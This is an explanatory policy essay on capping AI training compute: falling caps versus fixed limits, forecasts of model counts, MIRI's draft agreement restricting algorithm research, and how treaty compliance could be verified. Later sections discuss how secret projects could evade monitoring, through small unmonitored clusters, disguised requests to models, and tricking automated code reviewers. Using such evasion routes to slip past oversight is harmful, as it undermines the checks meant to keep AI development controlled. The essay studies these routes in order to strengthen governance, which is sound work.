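Some critics think the cluster limit is too low even at the start. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their ordinary peak speed would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computation. On this view, a limit of 64 H100s would be safe enough, because a cluster that size would need about 50 years to train a model as capable as today's largest, even if training became ten times as efficient. It would also lack the memory to train a model that large.

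The argument depends on how much efficiency improves. The critics allow for a tenfold gain over the whole period, but at a g of 3 efficiency would improve that much in about two years. They also differ from MIRI on the level the rule should protect. MIRI sets its cap 500 times below the largest runs because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. With a cap of 10^24, a limit of 64 chips would let an unmonitored run reach the cap in six months instead of two years. Someone who is confident that models at today's frontier are safe has good reason to prefer the higher limit.

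Other proposals set much higher thresholds. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, a treaty proposed by Miotti would regulate clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second (roughly 100 H100s), and one proposed by Aguirre would regulate those above 10^18 (roughly 1,000). President Biden's executive order asked cloud companies to report only clusters above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s), according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

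The two treaty proposals pair their looser cluster limits with a much higher cap, 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at Miotti's limit would need over 300 years to reach the cap, and one at Aguirre's about 32. MIRI's cap starts at the point where an unmonitored cluster could finish a prohibited run in two years. If the treaty caps fell threefold a year, Miotti's would reach that point in about 4.6 years and Aguirre's in about 2.5. They would take longer because they start by allowing runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's does.

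The burden of a 16-chip limit is fairly small. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own so many. The owner of a slightly larger cluster might have to move it to a monitored data centre, but would still own it and could use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. A two-chip limit would reach anyone with about $60,000 of equipment, including many small companies and university groups. Scher and colleagues expect the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, but they chose 16 partly because limits become less feasible as they fall.

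### How efficiency helps newcomers and leaders at once

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a general account of how cheaper training spreads abilities. They describe two conversions. Better chips increase the compute, b, that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars. Better algorithms increase the performance, p, that a developer gets from that compute:

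b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys a better model, so every developer can do more.

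An example with three developers shows both effects. Suppose an ability takes 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, which costs a million dollars. A large company can spend $100 million on a run, a small firm $100,000 and an individual $4,000, so only the company can afford the ability today. If g is 3 and chip price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The small firm can then afford the ability after about 19 months and the individual after just under four years. By the time the individual can afford it, the company's $100 million buys a model that would take about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods.

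Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large investors to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others to reproduce them later. In between, governments can study the danger and prepare. These investors may be able to help by using their better models for defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. Defence also becomes harder where performance has a ceiling, because once a leading investor's model is nearly perfect at a task, further progress mainly helps others catch up.

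The simplest form of the model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. In practice, leading companies widen their lead by spending more every year and keeping their best methods to themselves. Publishing an AI model's parameters narrows that lead, because it gives everyone the AI model's abilities at once, however much it cost to train.

Lowering the cap at the rate g cancels the performance effect for every company that obeys it. But the access effect continues, so a growing number of developers could train a model at the capped level or, if they broke the law, beyond it. In the example, the small firm and the individual can eventually do everything the company may lawfully do.

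Pilz and colleagues similarly think a collective pause is likely to work only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability. During a long pause, the access effect gradually gives more developers that capability, and preventing them from going further may require global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, Pilz and colleagues write, full control "may remain an elusive goal".

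### Who is above each level now

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models and estimates their training compute.

| Training compute above | Known models | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | Mid-2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | Mid-2025 |

The first figure is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the second from Scher and colleagues. For the third, Epoch AI names the 33 models, which came from twelve developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. The other developers include Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, three Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco. When developers do not publish enough to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores,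 and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is one reason for the 22 uncertain cases.

The list still had 33 models in November 2026, but the newest date from mid-2025, so the present number is certainly higher.

At 10^25 FLOP, a regulator deals with about a dozen companies, nearly all well known. Roughly 220 to 270 models fall between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP (the first row of the table minus the second). Under MIRI's agreement, US and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing before each run of that size began. As the cap fell, the range that needs approval would move down to sizes where there are more models and where fewer developers publish what they did.

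*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that accompanied Miotti's first draft treaty, defends a cap of 10^24 FLOP on the grounds that the great majority of AI development needs far less compute. This holds for a fixed cap. But if the cap falls threefold each year, by the third year it is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, half of what a developer needs to train a modest model of 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens.

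Much less is known about who owns the chips. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in May 2026 (*Our latest work*) that the leading developers did not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that a few cloud companies probably held a large share of it. There appears to be no public count of the organisations that own 16, 100 or 1,000 chips, so it is unclear how many more owners each cut in the cluster limit would affect.

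The stock of chips is also growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total stock grows at the same rate and the cap falls threefold a year, the number of cap-sized training runs the world's chips could carry out at once rises 7.5-fold a year, or more than 400-fold in three years. MIRI's agreement would let its governing council restrict chip production, which would slow the growth of the chip stock.

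So far, regulators have relied on developers to declare their own runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the declared figures or confirm that a developer has declared every run it must. With twelve developers, press coverage and rivals' suspicions partly make up for this, but they would help little with several hundred.

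### Forecasts for a limit that stays put

Even a fixed limit covers more models each year, because developers keep training larger ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will pass various levels by the end of 2028. They estimate how much compute there will be and then divide it among models in four steps:

1. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3, from past data.
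2. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after.
3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute, as it roughly has in the past.
4. They divide the rest by size. Since 2017, models in each tenfold band have together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest, used about 90 per cent of the total.

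They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each level at the end of the year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Level (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
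| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI made a separate forecast a month later, based on trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030. The 2030 forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

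Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 certain models and up to 55 in all, which fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45 for the end of that year. The forecast for 2026 cannot be checked without a new count. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts are reliable, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years, and some of the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128.

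A law may cover more or fewer models than the forecasts suggest. Some models will never reach the European market, and a law may exempt older ones, but a company that modifies somebody else's model may acquire duties. Kumar and Manning's data also include only notable models, those with many citations, many users, high costs or leading scores. This matters little near the frontier, but at lower levels of compute most models go uncounted. Of the 324 models Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 met its criteria for being notable. Such forecasts are therefore least reliable at the levels a falling cap would reach.

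Kumar and Manning did not model a falling limit, but their results give a rough idea of its effect. In a typical year they expect six to eight new notable models within about threefold of the largest run, 14 to 16 within tenfold and 20 to 24 within about thirtyfold. Each threefold drop in the limit therefore adds about seven models. In their median forecast, the yearly number of new models above a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP rises by eight to ten each year. If the limit fell threefold a year, that number would rise by about 15 to 17 each year, and by more if models that are not notable were also counted.

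### Limits that follow the largest developers

A regulator could keep its work manageable by using the trigger already mentioned, set at a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that an agency could update it every three months. With this trigger, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, compared with a growing total of up to 306 models above 10^25. Epoch AI uses a simpler rule for its database, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when released.

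The number stays steady only if compute stays concentrated in a few runs. Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval is 6 to 35 models a year. Epoch AI forecasts 11 models within tenfold of the largest run in 2030 if past trends continue, 3 if only one or two companies keep investing, and 56 if the industry spreads out.

A limit of this kind lets ability rise quickly. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates, and g is 3, the ability a model can have without reaching the trigger grows each year as if developers had 13.8 times as much compute. After three years, a model just below the trigger would match one trained with the original methods and about 2,600 times as much compute as the original trigger allowed. That may be acceptable for a trigger aimed at the newest and least understood models, but a limit of this kind cannot serve as a cap, because that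 would be circular for the reason given earlier.

A limit on cost, like the $100 million condition in SB 1047, is another way to keep the number of covered firms steady. Cheaper chips and better algorithms do not bring more firms under it, but they improve what the same money buys by a factor of about 4.2 a year. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, a cost limit cancels the access effect and leaves the performance effect, while a falling cap does the reverse.

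The next table compares four rules that all start at 10^24 FLOP and $1 million. It assumes that g is 3, chip price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, and the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year.

| Rule | Cost of a run at the limit after 5 years | Compute the same run would take with first-year methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap falls threefold a year | $790 | 10^24 |
| Limit stays at 10^24 FLOP | $190,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
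| Limit stays at $1 million | $1 million | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Limit stays at a tenth of the largest run | $400 million | 5 × 10^29 |

The fewer people a rule affects, the more capable the models it allows. None of the four units keeps both the number of people affected and the capability of allowed models steady, and no other unit could while training keeps getting cheaper.

A law can also apply to developers instead of models, covering companies whose revenue or research spending passes a certain level. The policy writer Dean Ball, who later proposed rules of this type, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter post, that compute was the wrong thing to measure because it is a cost, and companies try to reduce their costs whether or not a law gives them another reason to. Few companies want to become smaller, though rules based on size still distort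 their choices, as the Dodd-Frank Act does by treating banks differently according to how much capital they hold.

Ball also described a version of the dilemma over whether to raise a threshold. To show how quickly smaller companies catch up, he cited an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with about an eighteenth of its parameters. He concluded that compute thresholds should trigger reporting requirements at most, and that governments should rely on existing law, voluntary standards and better testing.

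His first criticism also applies to company-based rules. If a law covered developers with revenue above $500 million, the number of companies covered would probably stay manageable, and they could not avoid the law by training more efficiently. But the law would not cover a start-up with no revenue that trained the same model. As algorithms improve, there will be more such start-ups, and they will be able to afford better models. A regulator could cover some of them by counting research spending or money raised from investors, since a young company usually spends heavily before it earns anything.

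Exempting smaller companies may be tolerable when a compute threshold only triggers oversight, because the largest companies are likely to reach a new ability first and a regulator with few staff can learn most by watching them. But if a cap on training compute applied only to companies above a certain revenue, a start-up could legally train a model that the law forbade Google to train.

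## Restricting algorithm research so that the cap can stay put

Instead of lowering the cap, governments could restrict the research that makes training more efficient. If this kept the efficiency factor, g, close to 1, a run at a fixed cap would produce roughly the same model every year, and inspectors would not have to look for ever smaller clusters.

How close to 1 it would have to be depends on how long the cap must last.

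| g under the restrictions | Years until a fixed cap is ten times too loose |
|---|---|
| 3 (no effect) | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 1.2 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 24 |
| 1.05 | 47 |

MIRI's staff think a halt might have to last decades. To keep a cap within a factor of ten of the right level for 30 years, governments would have to hold g to an average of 1.08. Weaker restrictions would only delay the point at which governments had to lower the cap.

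### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft restricts both the size of training runs and research on algorithms, because Scher and colleagues expect that limiting only one would let AI keep improving through the other.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP applies to new models. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose parameters are public, but think governments can prevent large modifications to those models.

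For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist. "Method" covers architectures, optimisers, ways of selecting or generating data, ways of spreading training over many chips, and reinforcement learning algorithms, but not prompting, which does not change a model's parameters. MIRI's staff expect the list to contain methods from before the agreement, so an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

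The draft leaves the contents of the list to the technical body, so that body would have to decide whether developers may train on the outputs of stronger existing models. If it allowed this, models trained at the cap could catch up with models trained on far more compute, even if all research on new methods stopped.

The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
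- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning legal but monitored. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

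The technical body could propose changes to both the research rules and the compute levels, which the United States or China could veto. The 30-day emergency power held by the body's head would also cover both. Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite the ban, so the body could also test models trained under the limits to decide whether the levels needed to change.

### Why the cap starts low

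The main reason for a low starting cap is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI's staff describe their numbers as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little with methods discovered illegally afterwards. They compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

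MIRI's staff also worry that existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI's staff hope that the truly unacceptable level of capability is above that of today's best models, but they don't know how far above, so they recommend staying below today's frontier.

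The low starting cap also has to allow for one or two years of progress before the agreement takes effect. If g is 3, a run at the cap after two years would match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run using today's methods, nearly twice the training compute of gpt-oss-120B. But MIRI's staff note that more recent data appear to show much faster progress. If g is 16, the run would match one of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, half the size of the largest runs so far. The wait could therefore use up most of the safety margin before the research restrictions began.

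Research restrictions are meant to protect whatever margin remains. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at a g of 3. They also note that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist. Approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that no cap would be useful.

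### Whether a compute cap would slow research by itself

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or in the earlier models they were based on. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

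He read the original paper for each innovation and estimated the total compute used to train every model in it. For the Transformer, this included the ablation studies. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips at once but few operations in total. Where a paper gave too little information, he sometimes asked its authors or left the value blank.

The table shows some of his estimates. The last column assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed used earlier for 16-chip clusters.

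| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Network architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm | Simpler normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Faster attention calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 22 hours |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | Needs about 50 H100s |

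Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so the researchers could check the results without training a whole model.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on the total operations each may use, and which under a cap on the hardware each may have. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's agreement would allow on an unmonitored site. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

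The caps he tested are much stricter for researchers than MIRI's, because he counted all the experiments in a paper together, whereas MIRI's cap applies to each training run. Under MIRI's cap, a company could run any number of experiments below 10^24 FLOP, though those above 10^22 would need approval.

Barnett's estimates could be too low. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and he did not count earlier work that an innovation built on or later work that confirmed it at larger scale. His sample also leaves out post-training methods and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small models. So researchers could have used less compute than they did.

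Compute use is also rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. They would do so only if researchers needed that much compute and had not used more simply because they had it.

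*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study from outside MIRI, also concludes that hardware limits alone would not stop progress. It distinguishes advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that do not, and argues that the second kind would continue under even the strictest controls. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite its developers' limited access to hardware.

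Economists have studied a related question, whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from speeding up AI research. They analyse it using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can make progress by hiring more people or running more AI researchers. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers achieve little without more chips.

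*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ with two models and gets opposite answers. In the main model, compute and labour are good substitutes. The other model accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow, and it puts σ at about zero. The data on research compute and wages are limited, and the disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour and the compute needed to run AI researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that nobody has publicly established to what extent compute limits frontier research.

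Even if σ is near zero, a cap on the size of training runs may not slow research. In the second model, compute is scarce because experiments must grow along with the largest models. Under a cap, the largest legal model stops growing, so full-scale experiments take up a smaller share of a company's chips as its stock grows. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, or more than 3,000 such runs a year. Under MIRI's agreement, the approval process and the list of methods, rather than the cap, would prevent the company from using those runs to test new algorithms.

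### Whether governments could detect forbidden research

Algorithm research can be done without a large data centre, which uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the world's clusters of about eight H100s, which is enough hardware to have developed around half of the innovations Barnett studied. An approach other than deep learning might need only a few people with ordinary computers. Governments would also have to prove to each other that they had no secret projects. *The Closing Window* points out that countries that keep inspectors out of military sites may also keep them out of secret research programmes, and that rivals would remain suspicious whether or not such programmes existed.

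Proponents reply that governments can monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in former AI companies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a similar effort paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work.

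Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects. He suggests rewards modelled on a US programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In known laboratories, AI systems could read research code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that nobody could trick those systems.

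A secret group would also risk detection when it used its discoveries. Researchers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so the group would need to test its methods on large clusters, where inspectors would review the code. This protection weakens as illegal methods improve. If a secret method made training ten times more efficient, a run of 10^23 FLOP would match a run at the cap that used permitted methods, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in about 73 days.

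The restrictions could still work without catching every violator. If frontier AI research were a crime, most companies and investors would leave the field, and Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of the effect on g because it relates efficiency to all the research done so far. If effort fell to 10 per cent of its present level and stayed there, efficiency would improve by about 9 per cent in the first year and roughly double in ten years. At 1 per cent, it would improve by about 9 per cent in ten years. If g stayed at 3, a fixed cap would be 59,000 times too loose after ten years.

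These figures use Tadepalli's central estimate of how much efficiency grows with research effort. At the top of his range, efficiency would grow almost fivefold in ten years with 10 per cent of the effort. The calculation also assumes that the researchers who continue are about as productive as those who stop, and that AI systems do not replace those who stop.

### Scientific freedom

Rules against teaching and publishing would restrict scientists more than most technology laws do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that governments seldom monitor algorithm research, partly because they worry about harming innovation and about whether they could oversee the research competently.

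It would also be hard to define which research to ban. Whether a method is forbidden would depend on how much it improves general-purpose AI, which researchers often can't know before they try it. The Muon optimiser, for example, spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models, so a ban that covered it would have to cover a great deal of small-scale research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary here. They point to US law, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in the private sector. US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear secrecy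 is also an imperfect comparison because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, knowledge of AI methods is already widespread in the private sector.

The agreement would also allow countries to respond to research aimed at superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues would require any strike to be necessary and proportionate, and the two leading countries would review it afterwards. They accept that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers, but reply that without an agreement, a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power. That argument has little force for anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or far away. Scher also warns that poorly designed checks could help governments repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

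Some of his proposed checks would interfere with research less than others. Whistleblower channels place no limits on lawful research, but reviews before publication could delay all work close to the boundary. He suggests automating these reviews and having researchers register sensitive projects in advance, so that fewer people break the rules by accident. These measures would reduce the burden, but an official would still decide which questions scientists may study.

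### Methods that are already public

Governments can't recall a method that researchers have published. *The Closing Window*, which Barnett also wrote, rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and a failure of research restrictions as only difficult to reverse. Companies and smaller groups still publish efficient methods for training on scattered computers, which could make the chip limits easier to evade.

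Proponents would set the cap with existing methods in mind and stop further progress, so they would not need to erase what people already know. But a ban on new methods would not stop people from combining old ones more effectively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants made training 6.7 times faster with ideas taken directly from published papers and software. Developers under MIRI's agreement could make similar gains with permitted methods, so efficiency would probably keep rising for some time after new research stopped.

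MIRI could allow for this backlog by setting the cap even lower. The technical body could also approve only methods that had already worked together in large runs, but it would then have to reject combinations that anyone could read about.

Public methods accumulate while governments negotiate. Scher suggests that companies could protect their secret methods and valuable training data in the meantime. The open research community would still have its existing knowledge, which he thinks may be only several months behind the frontier. The protection would mainly delay secret projects at the start of an agreement.

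### AI systems as researchers

Restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Someone with a suitable model would need only chips, and could run many copies without recruiting experts who might report the project. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people, and with fewer legal and moral objections. Software on monitored chips could check users' requests to models for forbidden research. Governments could also allow only approved models to run. Scher warns that users might disguise their requests, and that developers can't yet prove that a model is unable to do research. Limiting computer code to, for example, 5 per cent of training data could make new models less suited to this research, but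 it would not change existing models.

MIRI's agreement lets people keep using those existing models. When Scher and colleagues published it in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that the models of the time could speed up progress towards superintelligence by much. If the models in use when an agreement begins can speed it up substantially, governments will have to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train new ones.

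That is much harder, because a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s might be enough to run AIs that do the research. To keep the research ban effective, inspectors would have to find clusters well below that limit, which is also why a falling cap is hard to enforce.
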